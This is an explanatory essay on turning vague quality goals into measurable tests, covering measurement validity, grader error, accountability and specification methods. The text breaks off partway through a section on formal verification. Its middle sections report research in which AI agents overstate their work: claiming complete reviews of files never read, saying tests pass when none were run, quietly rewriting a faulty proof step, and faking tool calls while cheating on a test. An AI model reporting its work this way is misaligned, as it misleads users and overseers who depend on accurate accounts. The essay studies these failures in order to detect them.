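# Converting Vague Quality Objectives into Measurable Tests for AI Accountability

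## From an objective to a test: the basic ideas

People usually ask an AI system for what they want in ordinary words, such as a good answer, a finished program, a fair shortlist of job applicants, or a web page faithful to the design. Requests like these give an objective but no way to check the result. Turning an objective into a measurable test means deciding what counts as evidence of the desired quality, collecting that evidence, and setting how much is enough. The need for such tests has grown with AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task over many steps using software tools. An agent typically finishes by reporting that the work is done, and somebody has to decide whether to believe it.

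Suppose a shop uses an AI system to answer its customers' messages. The manager's objective is that support replies should be good. At the end of the month, the manager wants to know how many replies were good.

### Four levels between a word and a number

Psychologists use the term "construct" for something people want to measure but can't observe directly, such as how good a reply is. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that evaluating generative AI poses the same difficulty that social scientists have long had in measuring ideology or media bias. To address it, they borrow a four-level scheme from Adcock and Collier's article *Measurement Validity* (2001), which urges researchers to keep disputes about concepts separate from problems of measurement.

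The top level is the background concept, which covers everything people might mean by a word like "good". A good support reply could be correct, polite, quick, cheap for the shop, or so clear that the customer never writes again. These qualities can conflict, and a manager watching costs means something different by "good" than a customer who wants a refund.

The next level down is the systematised concept, an explicit definition. The shop might define a good reply as one that answers the question the customer asked, agrees with the shop's written policy, and tells the customer what happens next. Wallach and colleagues want the definition to include indicators (variables someone could observe and count) and a rule for combining them. Here there are three yes-or-no indicators, and all three must be yes. The definition becomes a specification once it is written precisely enough to check a reply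 against. This step involves deciding what matters and to whom. For example, the shop chose to leave politeness and speed out of its definition. Wallach and colleagues emphasise this step because people who can't read code can still argue about a definition.

The next step, called operationalisation, is to build the measurement instrument, the procedure that produces values for the indicators. The shop needs a grader, which can be a program, a person or another model, to deliver the verdict. It also needs a rubric, which lists the criteria the grader scores against and gives examples for awkward cases. Finally, it needs a threshold, the score required to pass, which here is three out of three.

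The last level is the measurements, the numbers the shop gets when it applies the instrument to real replies. The shop must also choose which replies to sample, since Monday-morning delivery questions won't reveal much about refunds at Christmas. The share of replies scoring three out of three is a proxy for the share of good replies, and someone still has to check whether the proxy is valid. If it isn't, the fault may lie at any of the levels above.

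Wallach and colleagues complain that machine-learning researchers often jump from the background concept straight to the instrument. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping in language models, offered only a high-level definition of a stereotype and relied on crowdworkers' own understanding for the rest. The definition did not specify whether a factually true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype, so each crowdworker had to decide alone. The habit is widespread. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, cite a systematic review of 445 benchmarks (standard test sets) for language models. More than half rested on a contested definition or on none, and for slightly under half, the creators reported no validation.

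### Validity and reliability

Suppose the shop's test gives a result of 64%. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting that 64% as a measure of good replies.

The idea comes from psychological testing. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) discusses how to test for a quality that no available criterion fully defines. Testers can't just compare such a test with the right answers, so they have to build a case from indirect evidence. If a questionnaire measures proneness to anxiety, its scores should rise with acquaintances' ratings of tenseness and be nearly unrelated to social class. The shop can reason the same way. Replies that pass should lead to fewer repeat messages about the same problem, and the pass rate shouldn't depend on the font.

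Cronbach and Meehl's example of the thermometer suggests that human judgement need not be the final standard. The thermometer's readings first had to agree roughly with what felt hot to the touch. Later, people trusted it over their own sense of touch because its readings were more consistent and fitted better with everything else they knew about heat. A grader that the shop first checks against the manager's opinion could in principle end up better than the manager, though the shop would need the same kind of evidence to show this.

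Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, argued that validity is a property of the meaning of a score, not of the test itself. The shop's rubric may well provide evidence that replies follow its policy but no evidence that customers are satisfied. Messick also identified two major threats to validity and held that both are present in every assessment.

One is construct underrepresentation, where the test leaves out part of the construct. The shop's three questions don't cover manners, so a correct but insulting reply scores three out of three.

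The other is construct-irrelevant variance, where the score depends on something other than the construct. If the grader is a second language model that favours long, fluent prose, a system can score higher by padding its replies. Messick would call this irrelevant easiness. Irrelevant difficulty lowers scores instead. If the policy check searches for the English word "refund", for example, correct replies to Spanish-speaking customers fail. Some research supports the concern about fluency. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou et al., 2025) describes findings that model graders often mix up separate criteria, such as fluency and relevance, and apply a criterion differently from how their instructions define it.

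Irrelevant difficulty can greatly lower a score. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by the AI company Anthropic, reports that the company's model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing computational research. The grader had marked "96.12" wrong because the expected answer was "96.124991…", some task descriptions were ambiguous, and some tasks involved randomness that made an exact match impossible. The score rose to 95% after Anthropic fixed these problems and also gave the model less restrictive software to work through, so the fixes don't account for all of the increase.

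Messick admitted that people can disagree about what counts as irrelevant. Politeness is irrelevant to a manager who only wants correct answers, but part of the construct for one who wants customers to come back. The grader can't settle this, so the definition has to specify whether politeness counts.

Reliability is a separate property, the degree to which repeated measurements of the same work agree. If the grader passes a reply on Monday and fails the identical reply on Tuesday, reliability is poor. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, summarise the classical theory, which writes an observed score X as a true score T plus random error E:

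X = T + E, with reliability = variance of T ÷ variance of X.

If scores across the shop's replies have a variance of 10, and 8 of that comes from stable differences between replies, reliability is 0.8. Adding measurements raises reliability. By the standard formula, doubling the number of comparable questions raises a test's reliability from 0.6 to 0.75. But the name "true score" is slightly misleading, because T also includes consistent errors. If the scoring always favours long replies, that bias becomes part of T, and averaging can't remove it. Systematic error of this kind is a problem of validity rather than reliability, which concerns random error.

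Graders can also agree by chance. Two graders who each pass 90% of replies at random will agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), which is why researchers use statistics that discount chance agreement. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, examined 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no such statistic. Caban chose the papers to cover known kinds of failure, so the proportion shouldn't be read as a rate for the whole field. Even a high agreement statistic doesn't show that the grades are correct, because graders who share a bias can all give the same wrong answer.

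### False accepts and false rejects

A test can misjudge a reply in two ways. It can pass a bad reply, which is a false accept, or fail a good one, which is a false reject. Suppose an experienced supervisor reads 100 replies carefully and finds 60 good ones. The shop's test passes 54 of those 60 and 10 of the 40 bad ones.

| | Test passes | Test fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good replies | 54 | 6 (false rejects) | 60 |
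| Bad replies | 10 (false accepts) | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 64 | 36 | 100 |

The test passes 64% of replies, close to the 60% that are actually good. But 10 of the 64 passing replies, about 16%, are bad, and an accurate average doesn't help a customer who gets one of them. The two rates are close only because the test also failed six good replies, which partly offset the ten bad ones it passed.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out the consequences for graders that are themselves language models. Let q₁ be the share of good replies the grader passes (54/60 = 0.90), q₀ the share of bad replies it fails (30/40 = 0.75), and θ the true share of good replies. The expected pass rate p is then

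p = (q₀ + q₁ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀) = 0.65θ + 0.25.

With this grader, a system that never wrote a good reply would pass a quarter of the time. Real tests have done worse. Caban cites a study in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of airline-booking tasks. If a system improved from 60% good replies to 80%, its pass rate would rise only from 64% to 77%, so the test would miss about a third of the improvement. If roughly 71% of replies were good, the two kinds of error would cancel out and the pass rate would match the true share, but one in ten passing replies would still be bad.

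Turning the equation round recovers the truth from the raw score:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1) = (0.64 + 0.75 − 1) / (0.75 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.60.

This repairs the average and nothing else. The shop still has no idea which 10 of the 64 replies are the bad ones.

The correction also takes human labour, because someone has to label a set of replies by hand to estimate q₀ and q₁. In a worked example by Lee and colleagues, with error rates much like the shop's, it took about 200 labelled cases to get a confidence interval narrower than ten percentage points. They also tested seven model graders on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two chatbots' answers. Estimating the result directly from the same number of human labels would have been more precise than using any of the seven graders with correction. Comparing two systems is harder still, since a grader may be more lenient with one than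 with the other. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that when two systems are nearly tied, even a modest remaining bias can make the worse system appear better, and asks evaluators to publish the grader's error rates next to its scores.

Which error matters more depends on the use. Lowering the threshold to two out of three would correct some of the six false rejects but let more bad replies through. The shop may not mind this for questions about opening hours, but it will for promises of refunds. The error rates also change once people make the score a target, because a measure then tends to stop tracking its construct, an effect known as Goodhart's law.

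### Where a verdict comes from

The easiest verdict to get on a support reply is the model's self-report, its own statement about what it did or how good the result is, such as "I've processed your refund." A separate grader can also read the conversation and form another verdict, or someone can check the observable outcome, which is the state of the world after the work. In an example from Anthropic's guide, an agent that books flights may write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

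A self-report measures something other than the quality it describes. Peh and colleagues make this point about people, whose answers to questionnaires on AI skill record what they believe about their skill. The tone of an AI system's self-report also reveals little about whether it is reliable. Dykstra (2026) observes in *Accountable partial understanding* that people say "I don't know" or hedge in ways their colleagues have learned to read, whereas current systems write in nearly the same fluent register whether or not they have a sound basis for what they say. We therefore have to measure how often their reports are wrong.

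Anthropic's guide sketches a test for an agent handling a frustrated customer's refund, which combines the approaches of the other two sources. A model uses a rubric to grade whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly, and stuck to the policy it had looked up. Programs check that the ticket is marked resolved, that the refund has gone through, that the agent verified the customer's identity, and that the refund was no more than 100. The two kinds of check cover different parts of "good", since the database doesn't record empathy and the conversation alone can't prove that the refund was paid.

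However, if the agent itself sets the ticket to "resolved", that outcome is still a self-report. A record from the payment company is better evidence because the agent can't enter it.

Outcome checks can also reject good work. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in τ2-bench, a simulated customer-service test, after finding a loophole in the airline's policy. Anthropic considers this solution better for the customer than the expected answer, but an airline might not accept it. A more accurate grader wouldn't settle that disagreement, because it is about whose interests the test should measure.

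### What accountability requires

The standard definition of accountability comes from the study of government. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, describes a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a court or a regulator, or in the shop's case the manager or a customer with a complaint. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies this definition to AI and maintains that there is no accountability without the possibility of a sanction. Nobody can usefully fine a language model, so whoever built it or runs it has to answer the questions and face the consequences. Dykstra adds that a colleague who approves a change can later face questions and penalties, but an agent's approval makes no one responsible unless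 people have arranged for someone to be.

A test serves this relationship when it gives the forum a criterion and evidence to judge by. The criterion must be set beforehand, because a shop that defines "good" after seeing the replies can always find a definition they meet. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that a criterion is clear enough if two experts, working separately, would reach the same verdict. The evidence must come from a source other than the model. If an agent writes the reply, writes the test and then announces a pass, the forum still has only the agent's own account.

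Someone must also be able to contest the result. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), a study of software that matches patients to clinical trials, draws on the requirement, from earlier work, that people be able to inspect, justify and contest decisions. In the shop's case, a customer whose complaint the system closed as "resolved" must be able to get a person to review the policy, the payment record and the grader's marks, and that person must have the power to overturn the verdict. If the customer is right, the shop has found a false accept and can add the case to the set it uses to check the grader.

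## Letting the agent report its own success

The simplest way to measure whether an agent has finished a job is to read its final message and count the job as done if the agent says it is. Many people already work this way. For example, a developer gives a coding agent a task, leaves, and comes back to a short summary of edited files and passing tests. The summary takes almost no effort to produce, and anyone can read it.

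An agent's report on its own work also tends to leave out most of what the agent did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared agents' final reports with logs of their actions, using SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 real coding sessions. The median session contained 59 actions, and the median report contained four claims. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven. That alone isn't a fault, since a summary has to leave things out, but about a third of the claims concerned outcomes, which a reader can't check from the summary. In one session the agent reported "All tests pass" after searching through the test files without running any tests.

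### Turning "honest about its work" into a test

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) measures how often such reports mislead. Its benchmark, OverclaimBench, consists of five jobs in which an agent reviews a set of files and writes a one-page brief. The jobs are to audit the security of a billing service, review the configuration of a cloud system, decide whether a payments service is ready for release, vet 240 mathematical proofs, and plan a software team's next round of work from 519 documents. The researchers planted one to four defects in each set of files, such as a fraud alarm whose automatic response was switched off. The jobs are long but feasible, and each set is small enough for any of the proprietary models to take in at once. The prompt also asks the agent to report how it scoped its review.

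The objective "honest about its work" is as vague as "good". Smyth and colleagues narrowed it to whether the agent's report matches the transcript, which is the surrounding software's record of every tool call and its result. They check this in two steps.

First, a program counts the files the agent touched. For each file, it finds the lines that appear in no other file. The file counts as touched if at least one of those lines entered the agent's context, the text available to the model. Seeing a filename in a list isn't enough. Files read by subagents (helper agents that the agent starts itself) count too.

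If the agent touched every file, the run counts as complete and no judge is needed. Otherwise, Claude Opus 4.8 judges the agent's report. It sees the report and the program's count of touched and untouched files, but not the transcript. It then decides whether the agent admitted the review was incomplete, didn't disclose this, or explicitly claimed a complete review.

To check the judge's consistency, the researchers collected eight verdicts on each incomplete run. All eight agreed in 91.1% of cases, which is evidence that the judge is consistent but not that its verdicts are correct. Most of the disagreements were about whether a report made a false claim or merely failed to mention the gap.

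### How often the reports misled

Smyth and colleagues tested twelve models, eight proprietary and four open-weight (models whose parameters anyone can download). Each model did each job 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three jobs involving code, which left 1,140 runs. In 774 of them, or 67.9%, the agent left at least one file untouched. It admitted this in 152 runs, didn't mention it in 213, and explicitly claimed a complete review in 409. The researchers count both silence and false claims as misleading, so they classify 80.4% of the incomplete runs that way.

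| Model | Incomplete runs | Admitted the gap | Silent about it | Claimed a complete review | Misleading share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 59.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 | 21 | 8 | 31 | 65.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 | 20 | 5 | 35 | 66.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 75.5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 75.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 | 10 | 5 | 42 | 82.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 | 13 | 14 | 48 | 82.7% |
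| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 6 | 12 | 22 | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 | 10 | 15 | 42 | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 | 8 | 46 | 28 | 90.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 96.2% |

The ranking depends heavily on whether omissions count as misreporting. Grok-4.6 made a false claim in only 8 of its 82 incomplete runs, so a test that counted only false claims would put it far ahead of every other model. But it failed to mention the gap in 54 more, and counting those runs puts it near the middle of the table.

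Suppose someone accepted a review as complete whenever its report disclosed no gap. If all 366 complete runs passed, 988 of the 1,140 runs would pass, or 87%, although only 32% were complete. About 63% of the accepted reviews would be incomplete, and the test would catch only a fifth of all incomplete reviews.

Some of the false claims are extreme. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened a single proof and reported that it had read all 240 in full. Omissions can be harder to spot. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service. This was true, but compiling a file doesn't put its contents into the model's context, and the agent didn't mention that it had looked inside only 136 of them.

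Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, against 32.4% for agents that had touched every file. The unread material probably caused the extra misses, rather than the false claim itself, because agents reported 83.2% of the defects whose evidence they had read in full and only 1.8% of the others. Runs that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, probably in part because many of them came from the proof review, where the defects were hard to spot. But anyone reading those reports knew that the review was incomplete and could send it back.

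Getting agents to do more of the work reduced the number of misleading reports, but did not make reports on incomplete reviews more reliable. In a further 1,200 runs with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited subagents. Requiring them cut incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600, and misleading reports from 276 to 183. But among the reviews that were still incomplete, the misleading share rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, so a reader would almost never learn from the report that something was missing.

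### What the count leaves out

OverclaimBench doesn't measure intent, so an agent that lost track of what it had read would get the same verdict as one that set out to deceive. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward reports that look complete, because graders often can't tell a finished job from a convincing summary. That would be a case of Goodhart's law, but they didn't test this explanation.

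How much of each file an agent reads doesn't affect the verdict either, since reading one line is enough for a file to count as touched. Among the runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines. In the proof review, one GPT-5.6-sol run read 57% of the lines but reported reading all 240 proofs, and the benchmark classed it as complete. The 67.9% figure therefore underestimates how often agents failed to read everything.

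The verdict also does not depend on whether the review was correct. In a separate test, Smyth and colleagues asked a model to sign off on a defective proof. In the runs where the model certified the proof, it wrote out the faulty step in its correct form without noting the change, and stated that it had checked the argument line by line. An agent that did this in the benchmark could still touch every file and be counted as complete.

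The rates also shouldn't be read as estimates for ordinary work. The researchers used only five jobs, developed them mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, and made them large because smaller ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour.

### Reports from real development work

The better evidence on ordinary work comes from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026). Yang, He and colleagues randomly sampled sessions from SWE-chat and took one work report from each, for a total of 435. One author compared each report with the preceding conversation and tool records, and another verified the result. They called a claim unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what the records established. Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 of those contained two or more.

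The true share may be higher, because claims that couldn't be confirmed or refuted from the records didn't count against a report. It may also differ in private companies, since the developers in SWE-chat chose to publish their logs. The closest figure from OverclaimBench is 35.9%, the share of all runs with an explicit false claim. The similarity is probably a coincidence, because Yang and colleagues counted false claims of every kind, while OverclaimBench counts only claims about which files the agent read.

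To find out what kinds of claims go wrong, Yang and colleagues used a separate set of cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted that it was wrong or unsupported. They started from annotations in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which studied developers' complaints across 20,574 sessions. Inaccurate self-reporting featured in 22.58% of the problems identified in that study, and its share grew over time even as the overall rate of problems fell.

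Yang and colleagues sorted 339 admitted claims into four categories, and some claims belonged to more than one:

- Overstated task success (69.3%), where the agent claimed that something was complete or working when it wasn't.
- Misreported observations (13.3%), such as reporting 14 pending tasks when the directory held ten.
- Faulty technical explanations (12.4%), such as presenting a guess about why an audio player was silent as the established cause.
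- Misattributed evidence (8.3%), such as calling a new fix "deployed and healthy" because of a health check on the previous version.

These percentages describe errors that users noticed. A feature that doesn't work is easier to notice than a wrong explanation, so overstated success may well make up a smaller share of the unfaithful claims in the random sample.

In one case, a developer wanted changes added to an existing pull request, a proposal to merge code into a project. The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". However, it had uploaded the work to the main project instead of the contributor's separate copy, which the pull request drew on. The developer found out because the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent failed once more before it found the right destination.

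Checking that the tests passed or that an upload had happened would not have caught this error. The developer wanted the pull request to contain the changes, so somebody had to look at the pull request. Across the admitted cases, users needed an average of 4.3 more messages to sort out the problem.

### Having another model check the report

Reading every log by hand defeats the purpose of delegating the work, so an obvious fix is to have a second model read them, but early results were poor. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) used τ²-bench, the simulated customer-service test in which a program checks the final state of the database. In 616 of 1,730 failed conversations, the agent told the customer that it had done something it hadn't, such as paying a refund. Five model judges then tried to tell these conversations from the successful ones. None scored above 0.65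 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, even when the prompt included the full task specification. The judges tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence of success.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also found their model judge too generous. In a sample of 99 claims, it rated 67% as supported by the log, while hand coding put the figure at 36%. The judges in both studies were models from 2025 or earlier, so these results may not apply to newer ones.

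Yang and colleagues had much more success with FaithDetector, which uses the newer model GPT-6 Astra. The detector receives the full report and the record of the session up to that point. It picks out the checkable claims, compares each one with the record, and returns a verdict with supporting evidence. It uses the four categories of error to guide its search.

FaithDetector achieved a macro-F1 of 93.06% on 2,356 claims from 409 of the randomly sampled reports. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims. Each F1 score combines how often the detector is right when it applies that label with the share of such claims it finds. FaithDetector scored lower on unfaithful claims (88.91%) than on faithful ones (97.21%). It missed about 13% of the unfaithful claims, and about 9% of the claims it flagged as unfaithful were faithful.

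Access to the record alone was not enough. Yang and colleagues gave the same model the same reports and records and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. It found 59.71% of them, against 86.98% for FaithDetector. The comparison doesn't show whether the improvement came from the list of error types, checking claim by claim, or both.

FaithDetector can't be used on an agent's final message alone, since it would have nothing to compare the claims with. Yang and colleagues also warn that training agents to pass an imperfect detector could teach them to evade it.

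### What a report can be used for

An agent's report is still useful for rejecting work and for deciding where to look. Admissions of failure seem much more trustworthy than claims of success. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) had coding agents build other agents to order and compared 61 of their final reports with the records. The records contradicted nine of the 40 reports that claimed completion and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure.

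This suggests that a developer can send work back based on an admission alone. But the sample is small. If one admission in ten were false, a sample of 21 would still contain no false ones about one time in nine. Admissions could also become less informative if training rewarded them, because an agent could then play down work it had finished. To guard against this, Yang and colleagues propose testing graders with three reports on the same work, one overstated, one accurate and one too cautious. A good grader would give the work the same mark each time and score the accurate report highest for honesty.

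An agent's report can also help a reviewer find the evidence. If the agent claims to have edited a particular file or run a particular command, the reviewer can check that entry in the log. *LEDGER* (2026) describes software that links an agent's claims to the actions and evidence behind them so that a person can review them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend linking a claim about an outcome, such as "all tests pass", to the action that verified it, and flagging the claim if no such action exists.

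Agents could make this easier by reporting what they checked and what they didn't. In one of the admitted cases, an agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program and assured the user that it would start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt. Yang and colleagues suggest an accurate version that gives the result of the stand-in test and adds that startup in the real program "remains to be checked".

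Accepting an agent's work requires evidence from a source other than the agent. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) illustrates this with an agent that needs permission for every message it sends. If the agent sends two messages with permission and a third without, and leaves the third out of its log, the log is identical to that of an agent that sent only the two permitted messages. An auditor who sees only the log can't tell the two cases apart. A separate gateway that records every message would reveal the third.

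Even a transcript recorded by the surrounding software, as in OverclaimBench, can be tampered with. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts.

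## Ways to write a vague requirement as a number, a test or a proof

Before anyone can check an agent's work against outside evidence, somebody has to write down what the work must achieve. Software engineers did this long before AI agents existed, because human contractors pose the same problem. Suppose a shop orders a new checkout page that "must be fast and easy to use". Glinz (2008) explains in *A Risk-Based, Value-Oriented Approach to Quality Requirements* that with such vague wording, the developers may deliver less than the shop expected, or more than it needs, which costs extra. The two sides may also disagree about whether the page is fast enough and have no criterion for deciding.

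### Four ways to specify the checkout page

The Goal-Question-Metric method (GQM) is a way of choosing what to measure. Victor Basili and David Weiss devised it in the late 1970s to study changes to flight dynamics software at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, as Basili recalls in the foreword to van Solingen and Berghout's *The Goal/Question/Metric Method* (1999).

A team using GQM first states a goal in five parts: purpose, focus, object, viewpoint and context. The shop's goal might be to improve (purpose) the speed and ease of use (focus) of the checkout page (object) for first-time customers (viewpoint) who shop on their phones (context). The team then writes questions whose answers would show whether it has reached the goal, such as how long customers wait before they can start typing, and how many of them complete the purchase. Finally, it picks one or more metrics to answer each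 question. *Bridging the Gap Between Business Strategy and Software Development* (Basili, Heidrich and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of a manager who asks how fast a company processes change requests, which is measured by the average time, the standard deviation, and the percentage of cases that exceed a limit.

GQM links every number to a reason for collecting it, which makes useless and missing data easier to spot. According to van Solingen and Berghout, Schlumberger's petrol-station equipment division adopted GQM after finding that some of the data it collected went unused while other data was missing. But choosing a metric doesn't determine what value is good enough.

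Planguage, a specification language developed by the engineer Tom Gilb, fills that gap. Gilb (2005), in *How to Quantify Quality*, defines a Scale, which is what to measure and in what units, and a Meter, which is a practical way of measuring it. The author of the specification then marks levels on the scale. The shop could write:

- **Scale:** seconds from tapping "Checkout" until the customer can type into the form, on a defined phone and connection.
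- **Meter:** timings from real customers' browsers over one week, taking the 95th percentile.
- **Past** (mid-range phone, mobile network): 5.5.
- **Fail** (same conditions): 4.
- **Goal** (same conditions): 2.

A 95th percentile of 2 seconds means that 95% of page loads take 2 seconds or less. An average can hide slow loads. If 90 loads take 1 second and 10 take 9 seconds, the average is 1.8 seconds, which would meet the goal, but the 95th percentile is 9 seconds, which fails. A page with a 95th percentile of 3 seconds hasn't failed, but the team still needs to make it faster.

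*Writing Usability Requirements and Metrics* (UXmatters, 2009) quotes a usability specialist who advises against making up the levels. The shop should instead test its current page and use the results as a benchmark. Glinz gives an example with relative levels, where the target is 50% less time than today and the minimum acceptable reduction is 30%.

The Volere method keeps a requirement's original wording and adds a number to it. In James and Suzanne Robertson's *Volere Requirements Specification Template* (2007), each requirement has a description in ordinary words, a rationale, and a fit criterion, which is a measurement that shows whether a solution meets the requirement. One description is that a system should respond fast enough not to interrupt the user's flow of thought. Its fit criterion is a response in under 1 second for 90% of requests and in no more than 2.5 seconds for any request.

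Keeping the description next to the number lets a reader see where they differ. One of the template's descriptions is that a product "shall appear authoritative", and its criterion is that 70% of potential customers agree they can trust it. People may well trust a friendly page that doesn't look authoritative, so a product could meet the criterion without fitting the description.

Quality attribute scenarios come from software architecture. Bass, Clements and Kazman, in *Quality Attribute Scenarios in Practice*, describe a requirement as an event with six parts. The checkout page needs at least two scenarios:

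| Part | Fast | Easy to use |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Customers | A first-time customer |
| Stimulus | 1,000 checkout requests a minute | Notices a mistake in the address |
| Artifact | The checkout service | The checkout page |
| Environment | The busiest hour of a sale | Halfway through an order, on a phone |
| Response | The form loads and accepts typing | The customer corrects the address and keeps the rest of the order |
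| Response measure | 95% of loads within 2 seconds | Within 30 seconds, with nothing else retyped |

It is easy to forget the environment when using the other methods, but a page that loads in 2 seconds at night may take 10 during a sale. Scenarios can also reveal work that developers need to plan early. Bass, Clements and Kazman once wrote that the details of a clear, easy interface were not a matter of architecture. They later changed their minds, partly because users can cancel an operation and return to the previous state only if developers have designed the system to allow it.

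### What replaces "easy to use"

Speed can be measured in seconds, but Glinz points out that no single metric exists for "user friendly". The international standard ISO/IEC 9126 splits usability into parts that require 28 metrics, and even those omit the share of failed or abandoned attempts, which Glinz considers important for a website with untrained, casual users. Gilb also suggests splitting a critical quality into 5 to 15 aspects and then finding a scale for each.

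Specialists don't agree on what usability is either. *Usability and User Experience Design and Evaluation* (2021) describes two rival conceptions, one focused on measuring whether people achieve their goals and the other on finding and removing the problems they run into. A checkout page can have a high rate of completed purchases even if every customer misreads the same button at first.

In practice, all four methods use a substitute. The Volere template turns "easy for 11-year-old children to use" into a requirement that 80% of a test panel of 11-year-olds complete a list of tasks within a set time. The shop could measure the share of first-time customers who complete a purchase unaided. This proxy is reasonable because anyone can observe it and the shop cares about it anyway. But it leaves out regular customers and counts people who finished only because they badly needed the product.

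The result from a small panel also depends heavily on chance. Suppose the shop tests 20 people and requires at least 16 of them to finish. A page that only 70% of first-time customers can use would still pass about one time in four. With 100 people and a pass mark of 80, it would pass less than one time in fifty.

### Checks that anyone can run

Once the shop has decided what it wants, it can write some of its requirements as assertions, statements that are true or false of a particular piece of work. For the checkout page, these might include "the total appears before the payment button" and "going back one step keeps the address", both of which a program can check. Microsoft's *Evaluating output quality* gives a similar list for an AI agent that prepares people for meetings. The agent gets 0 or 1 for an agenda with time slots and 0 to 2 for naming three risks grounded in the source material,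 and it must not invent facts. The items on such a list can also have weights, and two agents can agree on a list as their definition of "done" before the work starts.

A compound criterion such as "fast and easy to use" causes two problems. If a grader fails a page on it, the developers don't know which quality to fix. If the page is fast but confusing, one grader may fail it while another passes it because it is fast. Splitting the criterion removes both problems and allows a program to check speed while people judge ease of use.

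A criterion also has to be clear enough that someone who didn't write it knows what to look at, under what conditions, and what result counts as a pass. The agent needs the same information. Anthropic gives the example that a task in Terminal-Bench, a test for coding agents, could require a script without specifying where to save it, while the grader checks only one location. An agent could then write a good script and still fail. Anthropic recommends writing a reference solution that passes every check, which proves that the task is possible.

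Example-based tests run a program on particular inputs and compare the results with known answers. For example, a basket with two £10 shirts and £5 delivery should come to £25. *Intent Formalization* (2026) treats even one expected output like this as a small formal statement of what someone wants. However, a checkout page could pass this test and still get the total wrong for three shirts.

Property-based tests check a general rule on many inputs that a program generates, often at random. A shop might choose the rule that removing an item from a basket never increases the total. The program then builds thousands of baskets, removes items, and looks for a basket that breaks the rule. When it finds one, it usually tries to simplify the basket so that a person can see what went wrong.

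With this rule, the program may well find a £52 basket that gets free delivery because the order is over £50. If the customer removes a £3 item, the goods cost £49 and delivery costs £5, so the total rises to £54. The page has worked as the shop intended, so the rule was wrong and the test produced a false reject. But the failure also reveals an exception that the shop forgot to write down.

Rules can be too weak as well. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) describes a model that was asked to add assertions to a working program and asserted that the length of a list is at least zero. This is true of every list, so the assertion cannot catch a bug. One way to find such assertions is to put deliberate mistakes into the program and see which assertions never fail.

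Models can also turn vague written criteria into programs. In *ExecRubrics*, Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein (2026) had three models convert criteria such as "coherence" into Python code, then tested how often the code gave the better of two responses a higher score. On a collection of arguments, the best of nine versions was right 91% of the time, compared with 76% for a small language model that applied the written criteria directly. On medical answers, the best of nine was right only 53% of the time, little better than guessing. A typical version would do worse on each set. The code always gives the same response the same score, and anyone can inspect it, but Dhole and colleagues warn that a model could learn to trigger the checks without giving a better answer.

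### Proving that a program meets its specification

Formal verification can cover every possible input, while tests cover only the inputs that someone tries. The developer writes a specification in a mathematical language, and a program called a verifier checks a proof that the code meets it. The specification usually includes preconditions, which are assumptions about the input, and postconditions, which must hold for the result.

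Suppose the shop wants a program that sorts prices from lowest to highest. An obvious postcondition is that the output is in order:

for all positions i < j, output[i] ≤ output[j].

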